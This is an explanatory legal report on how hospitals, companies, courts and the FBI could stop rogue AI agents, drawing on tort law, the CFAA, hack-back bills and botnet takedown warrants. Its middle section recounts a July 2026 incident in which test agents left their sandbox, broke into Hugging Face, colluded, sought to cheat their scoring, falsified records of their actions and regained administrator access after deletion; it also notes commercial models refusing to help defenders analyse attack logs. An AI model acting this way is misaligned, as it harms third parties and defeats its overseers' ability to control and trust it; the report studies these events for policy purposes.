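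The resulting rule, called private necessity, lets a person interfere with someone else's property, including movable property, if this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, but the person must pay for any damage. The rule would suit the hospital well, because the team could shut down the program and the hospital would compensate the operator afterwards if the program turned out to have been doing something useful too.

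But private necessity is a defense to a lawsuit, and the CFAA is a criminal statute. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may recognize a necessity defense that Congress has not enacted. Even if they may, *United States v. Bailey* (1980) rules the defense out when the defendant had a reasonable legal alternative. The hospital can usually block the server's address and call the host. It has a serious necessity argument only if it cannot disconnect the affected system without endangering patients and nobody at the host will help.

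Trespass to chattels gives the hospital a different argument, that the agent is the trespasser. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered an auction-comparison site to stop sending automated queries to eBay. The site had been sending about 100,000 a day. The queries made up at most about 1.5 percent of eBay's requests, but the judge feared that other companies would do the same if he allowed them. eBay had first tried to block the queries, but Bidder's Edge used proxy servers to get around the block.

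*Intel v. Hamidi* later made such claims harder to win in California by requiring damage or impairment. In that case, a former employee had sent six mass emails to as many as 35,000 Intel addresses, and the court found that they caused neither. An agent that overwrites drug orders would easily meet that test, but the hospital would still have to attribute the agent's conduct to the operator.

Neither case authorizes a counterattack. eBay sued and won an injunction. The *Hamidi* court quoted the leading summary of American tort law on an owner's privilege to use reasonable force to protect possession of a chattel. That privilege covers keeping others off one's own property, so it supports the hospital's firewall. It is hard to extend to breaking into the rented server, whose owner has done the hospital no wrong.

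### Bills to allow hacking back

The case for changing the law is that victims know about an attack before anyone else does, and the police can't answer every call within minutes. Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019 to give victims more freedom to respond, but neither version got out of committee.

The bill would have given the victim of a persistent intrusion a defense to criminal charges under the CFAA. After notifying the FBI, the victim could have entered the attacker's computer to identify or monitor the attacker or to disrupt the continuing attack, but the attacker could still have sued.

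Even this bill might not have helped the hospital much. It excluded destroying other people's information on another computer, so the team could perhaps have interrupted the agent but not deleted its files. It also excluded remote access to an "intermediary" computer, meaning one that an attacker used but did not own or primarily control. A rented server does not clearly fit that definition, because the host owns it and the customer controls it.

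Critics' first objection to hacking back is that it may hit the wrong target. Attackers route their traffic through other people's machines, and when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face did not know whose they were. This objection is weaker when the defender only wants to stop an attack than when they want revenge. The hospital needs to know which machine is sending the commands, but not who runs the agent.

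The hospital also needs to know what else that machine does, and usually it can't. The server might belong to a dental practice that has itself been hacked, and might run the practice's appointment system. The Justice Department cites this risk in advising victims not to hack back. If a reputable host is available, the hospital can ask it to suspend the account. Self-help is most tempting when nobody answers, but the objection is particularly hard to answer then, because the machine is more likely to belong to an innocent third party or to be in another country.

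Hacking back against machines abroad risks escalation, since a foreign government might mistake a company's defense for an American attack. AI could make this worse. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, warns that rogue AI agents given real targets in cyber operations, whether run by the government or by private firms on its behalf, could set off escalation that is hard to contain.

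More recent proposals would license selected private parties instead of letting every victim act. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act. Letters of marque are commissions that once let private ships seize enemy vessels, and the Constitution still allows Congress to grant them. The bill would let the President commission private parties to act against foreign cybercriminals and seize their property. Commission holders would have to post a bond, which would provide some money if they made a mistake. But the bill targets criminal enterprises outside the United States, so it wouldn't cover a malfunctioning agent on an American company's server.

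A license for stopping agents could instead be based on the drone rules, requiring certified staff, approved tools and a report of each use. It would need a much better way to find out who else depends on the target, because that is harder to see than what is under a drone.

### Whether the agent's own break-in is a crime

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The hospital's team would clearly intend to enter the rented server, but it's much less clear that anybody intended the agent to enter the hospital's network, since by definition neither the developer nor the operator of a rogue agent intended its conduct.

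The Ninth Circuit addressed part of this problem on August 4, 2026, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (available on FindLaw). Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its users. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, and in March a lower court ordered Perplexity to comply.

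The appeals court lifted that order. It described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and held that the user, not the assistant, was accessing Amazon's computers. It also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. The court noted that Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. FindLaw (2026) reports that Amazon petitioned the full court on August 18, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left the ruling in place on September 10.

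The court limited its ruling to the facts before it, which are quite unlike the hospital's. The agent on the rented server connects directly to the hospital, not through a user's browser. Ropes & Gray warns that such a design may lead to a different result. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), expects courts to look more closely at what the software provider does. He suggests that at some undefined point the provider becomes the legally relevant actor.

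Calling the agent a tool doesn't settle the question of intent. Judge John Hinderaker asked during the oral argument, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. If it doesn't, a prosecutor has to show that a human had the intent.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests using the offense of reckless damage. It argues that a company could be reckless if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, disables the model's safeguards and leaves it a route to outside networks. But recklessness in section 1030(a)(5)(B) applies only to the damage, and the entry must still be intentional. A company that tried to confine its agent to a test environment can say it intended no outside entry.

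In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. He hadn't meant to do damage, but the court found it sufficient that he had meant to get into the computers. The case would help a prosecutor if an operator sent an agent into an outside system and it did more harm there than expected. It applies less well to an operator who intended no intrusion. A prosecutor might reply that a company that tells an agent to break into test machines intends a break-in, and shouldn't escape liability because the agent chose another machine. No court has ruled on that argument.

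Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) looks at the instructions the agent received. Someone who tells an agent to break in is guilty under the ordinary rules. If the instructions were vague, the outcome may depend on how foreseeable the break-in was. Courts can treat willful blindness (deliberately avoiding the facts) as knowledge, so refusing to find out how an agent gets results gives its operator little protection. The firm thinks criminal intent would be much harder to prove if nobody could reasonably have anticipated the intrusion, and easier to prove if the operator had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls.

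If the hospital deploys its own defensive agent with an instruction to stop the attack by any means, and the agent hacks back, the hospital's managers could be responsible.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could also matter beyond the civil case because it bears on foreseeability. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the July intrusion (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). If California proves this, OpenAI will find it harder to describe the intrusion as a surprise. OpenAI has responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

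Prosecuting a company for an agent's hacking is also difficult, because a company's criminal intent normally comes from its employees. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on culpability in AI systems, points out that corporate liability still requires a culpable human whose intent the law can attribute to the company. It cites the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver but found no basis for charging Uber. An employee who hacks a competitor can make the employer liable. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, writes that when an agent does the same, "the law treats it very differently, at least for now".

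Legislators could close the gap with a new offense. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, raises the possibility of making it a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of serious cyber harm. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases involving AI, but it does not create such an offense or change the elements of the existing crime.

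Victims have a better chance with civil claims, but the CFAA bars suits for negligent software design, which probably rules out using it against a developer merely for building an unreliable agent. Victims can still sue under ordinary tort law, and California has largely removed the defense that an AI system acted autonomously. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the plaintiffs in a suit filed in September argue that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", a claim OpenAI calls meritless.

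The uncertainty about intent could also affect the power to stop an agent. Investigators generally need probable cause to believe a crime has been committed to get a warrant, and an operator might object that an accidental intrusion isn't a crime. The objection is unlikely to delay investigators during an attack, when nobody can rule out a human attacker. It also weakens once the operator learns what the agent is doing. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. An operator who reads the hospital's warning and leaves the agent running will have trouble claiming that the next intrusion was unintended.

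## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, faced a real version of the hospital's problem in July 2026. Over a weekend, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into part of Hugging Face's network. Hugging Face could lawfully act only on its own machines and didn't know who was running the agents. OpenAI had the right to stop them but didn't know what they were doing.

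### From the first alert to the shutdown

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21. It had been running ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. They left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get information that would help them pass the test.

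Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run but advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and takes the service offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
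| July 8 | Agents start to reach the public internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise part of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents. |
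| July 20 | OpenAI connects them to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and starts containment. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research prototype. |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the intrusion began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The agents had gone from a single Hugging Face worker (a unit that processes datasets) to administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 workers in all and downloaded four private code repositories.

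OpenAI also gave access to outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

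The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, and they did not examine how the company responded to the incident. The account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own report and press interviews.

### What each party did and could have done

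**Hugging Face** acted as the owner of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Like the hospital, it needed no permission for any of this. It could also have taken more of its own service offline, though this would have disrupted its users.

Hugging Face's staff had more trouble with the investigation. They wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack commands because the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on the company's own computers.

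Hacking back would have been illegal under the CFAA, and it would probably have hit the wrong target. The agents had taken over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it to attack Hugging Face. A counterattack on that application would have damaged an innocent customer's system while the agents kept running at OpenAI.

Even with better information, Hugging Face would have struggled to tell an attacker from another victim. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. Until the two companies compared their findings, that address could equally have meant that someone had hacked OpenAI too.

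Hugging Face's defenses protected its network but didn't stop the agents. On July 19, six days after the intrusion ended, agents were still gaining administrator rights over OpenAI's internal systems. The defenses may not fully explain why the attack faded. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons they couldn't establish.

OpenAI ran the agents on computers it controlled, so it needed nobody's permission to end its own test. It could lawfully have ended the test on June 27, when its staff investigated the first alert, or kept the tests off after July 5. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

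Once OpenAI understood the problem, it stopped the active ExploitGym runs and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23 it believed it had shut down everything running on the prototype's model family, but it found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. An official who orders a company to shut down a model should expect similar delays, even if the company is willing.

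**The cloud hosts** probably had contractual powers they had no occasion to use. If Modal's terms resembled those of the large cloud companies, it could have suspended the hijacked application. That would have removed one base for the attack, but the agents were using several other online services. Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise its underlying platform.

OpenAI also ran part of its research systems on a public cloud. The cloud provider was better placed to stop the agents than Modal was, but suspending service might have interrupted much of OpenAI's other research. There is no sign that the provider knew about the agents before OpenAI did.

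**The FBI** received Hugging Face's report before OpenAI had identified its agents, according to *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, a Reuters account in CTech. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened a formal investigation, and the FBI declined to comment. The FBI could have asked the hosts for help or applied for warrants to search the computers involved. But the break-in lasted only from Saturday to Monday, and searching the hijacked application would have led investigators to a bystander first.

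**The Department of Homeland Security (DHS)** doesn't appear in either Hugging Face's disclosure or the Reuters account. It could have offered technical help and warned other companies. Its binding cybersecurity directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, so it could not have used one to make OpenAI end the test.

### If OpenAI had refused to stop, or could not

If OpenAI had told Hugging Face on July 20 that the test would continue, Hugging Face would still have had the same right to defend its network. It could also have asked a court for an emergency injunction, as eBay did against Bidder's Edge, and a judge can grant one within about a day if the evidence is clear. Hugging Face had clear evidence by July 20, but on the weekend of the attack it had none it could have used against OpenAI.

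The FBI would have been in a stronger position, because OpenAI could hardly have called the next intrusion an accident. Investigators could have sought a warrant to seize the OpenAI computers used in the crime, but they would have had to identify them and find out what else ran on them.

OpenAI's cloud host might have acted faster than a court or the FBI, since it would have needed no authority beyond its contract. But OpenAI was presumably a far more valuable customer than the small firm in the hospital example, and a host that suspends such a customer by mistake may lose the account. Apart from general emergency powers, no federal agency clearly had the power to order OpenAI to stop the test. The bill introduced that July would give DHS that power.

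The incident suggests how OpenAI might have tried to stop the agents and failed. On July 19, agents using a different internal model recovered signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting the agents' accounts was not enough, because the agents could make new ones. But OpenAI still controlled the underlying machines and could rebuild them.

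It would have lost that advantage if agents had copied the model weights to servers elsewhere. An injunction against OpenAI would then have achieved little, because OpenAI would have had no more right to enter those servers than Hugging Face had. Each server's host could still have shut it down, but someone would have had to find the servers and persuade every host to act. If a host refused, or if the server was a hacked home computer, direct action would have been the only option left.

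### The Medicare portal and the Claude tests

Hugging Face knew it had an intruder, but the Australian government was unaware when an OpenAI research model entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal on June 18. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that delivers Medicare, 84 days later, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

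Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's slow disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may have compromised three other government systems. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were also delays in Canberra.

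Australia had the authority to take its own portal offline, change the site's passwords and check the other systems without asking a court or OpenAI. For 84 days it had no reason to use that authority, because it hadn't been told there was an agent to stop.

Earlier notice might also have helped Hugging Face, because the Medicare breach came three weeks before the intrusion there. OpenAI would have found it hard to ignore a complaint from a foreign government in June. But its staff saw a warning of their own on June 27 and let the test continue, so an earlier complaint might not have been enough.

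Anthropic learned of its own cases only after OpenAI's disclosure, when it searched the records of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test environments connected. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to CyberScoop.

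The two organizations that noticed nothing could not have blocked the models, called a host or gone to the police. Anthropic could have ended each test immediately, but it learned what had happened only when it read the records afterward. A law that let officials order Anthropic to stop would not have helped either, unless it had also made the company check the records sooner.

### When a developer has to tell the authorities

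*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion may fall outside state laws on AI safety incidents in California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The New York and Illinois laws define such incidents in the same way.

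Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

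When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August investigation found that they had. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. These findings make it easier to argue that the agents used deception. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is still the hardest to meet, since the intrusion injured nobody.

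California officials had reached their view before that evidence came out. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena propose that developers should report incidents that are unexpected, reveal dangerous abilities or expose a security failure, even if nobody has been hurt. They would also let agencies share the reports more widely, because a report is of little use if it stays in a state office that has no power to act on it. They say deadlines could be relaxed for many incidents like the Hugging Face breach, so that companies can deal with the emergency first.

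That would be fast enough for officials to learn from an incident but too slow to help stop one, since the agents were in and out of Hugging Face within three days. Arnold and Llerena suggest a partial solution, which is to send a brief notice first and a full report later, but only when rapid reporting would interfere with containment. The first notice could go to the victim as well as the government, because the victim can start blocking the agent without anyone's approval.

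No reporting deadline would have helped on the weekend of the attack, because OpenAI could not report what it hadn't noticed. A reporting duty could have helped only if it had required companies to report earlier warnings like those of June 27 and July 5. But large developers run many tests at once, and officials might receive so many harmless alerts that they would miss a serious one.

### Investigations and lawsuits

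No published account shows that a government ordered OpenAI to stop anything. OpenAI shut the test down on its own, and Altman said on July 28 that the attack had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

The first formal request to stop came on August 3, when the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Altman. They asked OpenAI to "immediately cease and desist" from such tests until it could show that it could run them safely. The letter could not compel OpenAI to comply, and OpenAI had disabled ExploitGym two weeks earlier. The attorneys general also told the company to preserve its records and warned that it could face sanctions in any later lawsuit if it did not.

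The Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further on August 24 by subpoenaing documents in an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a Senate subcommittee was investigating how OpenAI had handled the breach. Both inquiries may establish what OpenAI knew and when, which the outside investigators did not examine.

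A public interest law group sued OpenAI on September 29 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Constantin reports that the suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. The group was not the victim of the intrusion, so it may struggle to show it has a right to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said he believes OpenAI had no malicious intent (FOX Business, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*).

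California's own suit followed in November, four months after the intrusion.

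## Botnets: court orders to disable code on other people's computers

If AI agents copied themselves onto hacked computers around the country, ordering their developer to stop them might achieve nothing. The FBI has dealt with a similar problem. Since 2011, it has repeatedly disabled criminals' software on computers whose owners didn't know the software was there.

A botnet is a network of computers or other devices that someone has infected with malicious software (malware) and controls remotely. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) describes two designs. In one, the infected machines receive instructions from central command-and-control servers. In the other, called peer-to-peer, the machines pass instructions to each other, so there is no central server to seize.

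Botnets are the closest working precedent for an agent that has spread in this way, because the authorities have nobody useful to send a halt order to. The controller is hiding or abroad, and the owners of the infected machines are innocent, numerous and usually unaware. So the authorities act on the machines themselves. The precedent matters less for an agent on a rented server, because the host can suspend the account.

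### Coreflood and the fraud injunction

The FBI's first operation of this kind targeted Coreflood, malware that recorded keystrokes to steal banking passwords. According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*, Coreflood had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. On April 12, 2011, a federal court in Connecticut let the government respond to signals from the infected computers in place of the criminals.

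Prosecutors had sued 13 unnamed "John Doe" defendants for fraud and illegal interception. They relied partly on 18 U.S.C. 1345, which lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop certain frauds. Until the case is decided, the court may take whatever action is "warranted to prevent a continuing and substantial injury." The government does not have to post a bond.

The Coreflood malware regularly contacted its command-and-control servers for instructions. The FBI seized five of these servers and 29 domain names, and the government set up substitute servers that sent the malware a command to stop. The malware started again whenever a computer restarted, so the substitute servers had to keep sending the command. They sent it only to computers in the United States.

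Within ten days, the daily signals from infected American computers fell by nearly 90 percent, according to the Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Signals from abroad fell by more than 75 percent, although computers there never received the stop command. This suggests much of the decline came from seizing the servers. Without them, the malware could no longer update itself, and antivirus companies updated their products to detect it.

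The stop command still helped. One hospital network found that Coreflood had infected about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware was no longer running, staff could investigate and make repairs instead of rushing to stop the loss of data.

The FBI gave internet providers the addresses of infected customers and asked them to pass on a notice. It directly contacted the victims it could identify, including about 20 hospitals and health care companies. Owners could opt out of the stop command. The government planned to fully remove Coreflood only from the computers of identifiable victims who consented in writing. No defendant came forward to object, and the court extended its order with a preliminary injunction.

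Section 1345 would be much less useful against a rogue agent. It applies when "a person" is committing or about to commit one of the listed offenses, which are mainly frauds and don't include computer damage. An agent that overwrites a hospital's drug orders isn't defrauding anyone, and its operator may not be either. Two bills in the 2021–2022 Congress would have extended the section to violations of the CFAA's damage provision affecting at least 100 computers within a year, but neither became law.

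### Orders won by private companies

Companies can go to court against botnets too. When the government announced the Coreflood operation, Microsoft said it had shared lessons from its own takedowns of the Waledac and Rustock botnets. In 2020, Microsoft won a preliminary injunction to disrupt the Trickbot botnet, relying on the CFAA, intellectual property law and tort claims.

These orders typically work through the companies that run domain names and servers. In 2014, for example, the government obtained a court order against the Gameover Zeus botnet. The court directed domain registries to block the names that the botnet's controllers used and to redirect the traffic to a substitute server.

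The hospital from the earlier example could likewise sue an unnamed operator under the CFAA and ask for an order requiring the host to cut off the agent's server. That would give it a way to compel a host that had ignored its calls. But the order wouldn't let the hospital enter other victims' computers, and it would do little against copies of the agent that needed no central server or domain name.

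### The 2016 change to search warrants

Until December 2016, a federal judge could usually issue a search warrant only for property in the judge's own district. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* describes two problems this caused for investigators. In 2013, Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge in Texas, refused to let them search a suspect's computer remotely because they couldn't say where it was. A large botnet might also have computers in all 94 federal districts and so require 94 warrants at once.

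The Justice Department asked for a change that September. The new Rule 41(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure took effect on December 1, 2016. It lets a judge in any district "where activities related to a crime may have occurred" issue a remote search warrant for computers elsewhere in either of two situations:

- **Hidden location.** Someone has used technology to conceal the district where the computer or information is.
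- **Damaged computers.** The investigation concerns a violation of section 1030(a)(5), the CFAA's damage provision, and the computers "have been damaged without authorization and are located in five or more districts".

The change mostly concerns which judge may issue a warrant. The usual requirements still apply:

1. An investigator swears to facts showing probable cause, a fair probability that the computers hold evidence of a crime or property used to commit one. This is a lower standard than "more likely than not".
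2. The application describes the computers to search and the things to seize.
3. If there is probable cause, the judge must issue the warrant.
4. Investigators normally have 14 days to carry it out, and must do so in the daytime unless the judge finds good cause for another hour.
5. They must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy. The judge may let them delay this, generally for up to 30 days.

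Rule 41 covers searching, seizing and copying. It doesn't mention deleting a program or changing a machine's settings, so the FBI describes both as seizures. For the KV botnet of hijacked routers, the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* argued that hackers had turned the routers into tools of crime, and that remote commands interfering with an owner's control of a router were therefore a way of seizing it. FBI agents with a warrant can also rely on the CFAA's exception for lawfully authorized police work.

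### Removing malware without the owner's consent

The FBI had planned to ask Coreflood's victims for written consent before removing the malware. In later operations, it removed malware with a judge's approval and told the owners afterward.

| Operation | Machines in the United States | What the court allowed | How owners learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange web shells, April 2021 | Microsoft email servers; the published papers black out the number | Copy and delete listed hacking scripts | Email and public notice, with a delay of up to 30 days |
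| KV botnet, December 2023; announced January 31, 2024 | Hundreds of home and small-office routers | Delete malware and temporarily block reinfection | Internet providers and public notice, with a delay of up to 60 days |
| PlugX, August 28, 2024, to January 3, 2025 | About 4,258 computers and networks | Make the malware delete itself | Internet providers and public notice, with a delay until as late as January 11, 2025 |

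**Exchange.** In early 2021, hackers used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to install web shells, small scripts that let them control a server from outside. Microsoft disclosed the attacks on March 2. Despite a public warning campaign, many shells remained four weeks later, and the FBI thought most of the owners were unlikely to find or remove them. The Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) includes the FBI's plan to enter each shell's password, copy the shell as evidence, and then delete it by sending a command through it. The warrant didn't let agents repair the flaws the hackers had used.

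**KV botnet.** Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had hijacked old Cisco and NetGear routers to hide the origin of its attacks on American infrastructure. The FBI used the botnet's own commands, which uninfected routers would ignore, to find the infected ones and delete the malware. It also blocked the routers from communicating with the rest of the botnet. An owner could undo the block by restarting the router, but the Justice Department warned in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* that this would leave the router open to reinfection.

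**PlugX.** Another Chinese group, Mustang Panda, used the PlugX malware to steal files. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the last PlugX warrant explains that French police had gained access to the server that controlled the malware. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. When an infected computer contacted the server, the FBI and the French police checked whether the computer was in the United States and, if it was, sent the command. A computer that was switched off would not contact the server, which helps explain why the Justice Department needed nine warrants over four months.

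In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had reset hijacked TP-Link routers. Russian military intelligence had compromised routers in more than 23 states and used some of them to send their owners to fake websites and steal passwords. Owners can undo the FBI's changes with a factory reset.

The most recent operation, announced on November 12, targeted Gootloader, malware that criminals used to break into computers and sell access to ransomware gangs. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that investigators, with court authorization, removed the malware from more than 100 servers and seized American domain names. Some of the servers hosted ordinary WordPress websites that the criminals had compromised. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security group, worked with internet providers and emergency response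 teams to find infected systems and help notify their owners.

### If nobody meant to commit a crime

Criminals or foreign spies ran all of these botnets. A rogue agent might have spread without anyone intending it. Investigators don't have to name a suspect under Rule 41(b)(6), but they do have to suspect a crime.

This would probably not stop the FBI at first, because investigators could not yet rule out a human attacker. They could also easily show damage. In the Exchange and KV cases, the FBI argued that installing unauthorized software impairs a machine's integrity. By that reasoning, a copy of an agent could count as damage even if it sat idle.

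The later warrants would be harder to get. A long cleanup needs a new warrant every 14 days, and each application must again show probable cause. If, before the third application, the operator produced records showing that nobody told the agent to spread, and cooperated fully, the copies would be just as dangerous as on the first day. But the case for a crime would be weaker, because nobody would have intended the agent to enter other computers and there would be no sign that the operator had knowingly left it running.

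A judge might still find probable cause, since the standard is low and the operator's account could be wrong. The FBI could also ask owners for consent, as it did with Coreflood. Consent makes a warrant unnecessary, but many owners would not answer. Congress could close the gap by allowing remote warrants for computers that unauthorized software has damaged, whether or not anyone committed a crime.

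The damaged-computer part of the rule also wouldn't cover an agent that rents its servers in the ordinary way, because nobody has hacked or damaged those machines. To enter one, investigators would need an ordinary warrant for the district where it is located.

### How long the warrants took

The time between the discovery of an intrusion and the first warrant has ranged from weeks to almost a year:

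- **Exchange:** 38 days from Microsoft's report to the planned start of the operation.
- **KV botnet:** more than six months from the first public warning about Volt Typhoon to the warrant of December 6, 2023.
- **PlugX:** about 11 months. Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia discovered the control server in September 2023 and that French police had taken control of it by July 2024. The first American warrant followed on August 28.

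These periods cover the whole investigation, and the judge may have taken little of that time. In the KV and PlugX cases, the FBI agents could swear to their affidavits by telephone. Most of the work probably went into finding the infected machines, gaining access to the control system and testing the commands. The FBI tested its KV command on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the botnet.

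An agent could do a lot of harm in that time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over a single weekend. A faster court procedure would save little time if the FBI still needed weeks to learn how to remove the software safely. Developers could shorten that work by giving the FBI a tested way to recognize and stop their agents before anything went wrong, though criminals would want it too.

### Code that changes, moves or crosses a border

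The FBI's methods depended on fixed features of the malware. PlugX contacted one server whose address was written into its code, and it had a built-in command to delete itself. An agent might have no fixed server or self-delete command, and its copies might use different file names or methods on different machines.

Whether a warrant still covers code that has moved depends on how investigators describe the targets. The Exchange warrant listed the exact location of every web shell, so it wouldn't have covered a shell that the hackers had moved. The PlugX warrant covered any American computer that contacted the control server and answered the FBI's query, including computers infected after the judge signed it. A warrant for an agent would have to describe its targets more like the PlugX warrant did, and the FBI would need an equally dependable way to tell the agent from legitimate software.

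The agent's design would also matter. If every copy relied on a model on the developer's servers, cutting off access would be much like seizing a command-and-control server. Copies that carried their own model weights would be more like a peer-to-peer botnet. The FBI disrupted one such botnet, Kelihos, by feeding the infected computers new routing information until they communicated only with an FBI-controlled server. Kapko (2026) reports in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* that another, Sality, lasted until September 2026 because of its peer-to-peer structure.

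If agents communicate with each other, as those in the Hugging Face intrusion did, the FBI might be able to use their channel to tell them to stop. Malware generally has to carry out a valid command, but an agent might ignore it or warn the other copies. The human controllers of a Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 devices have already tried to prevent the FBI from disrupting it, and failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

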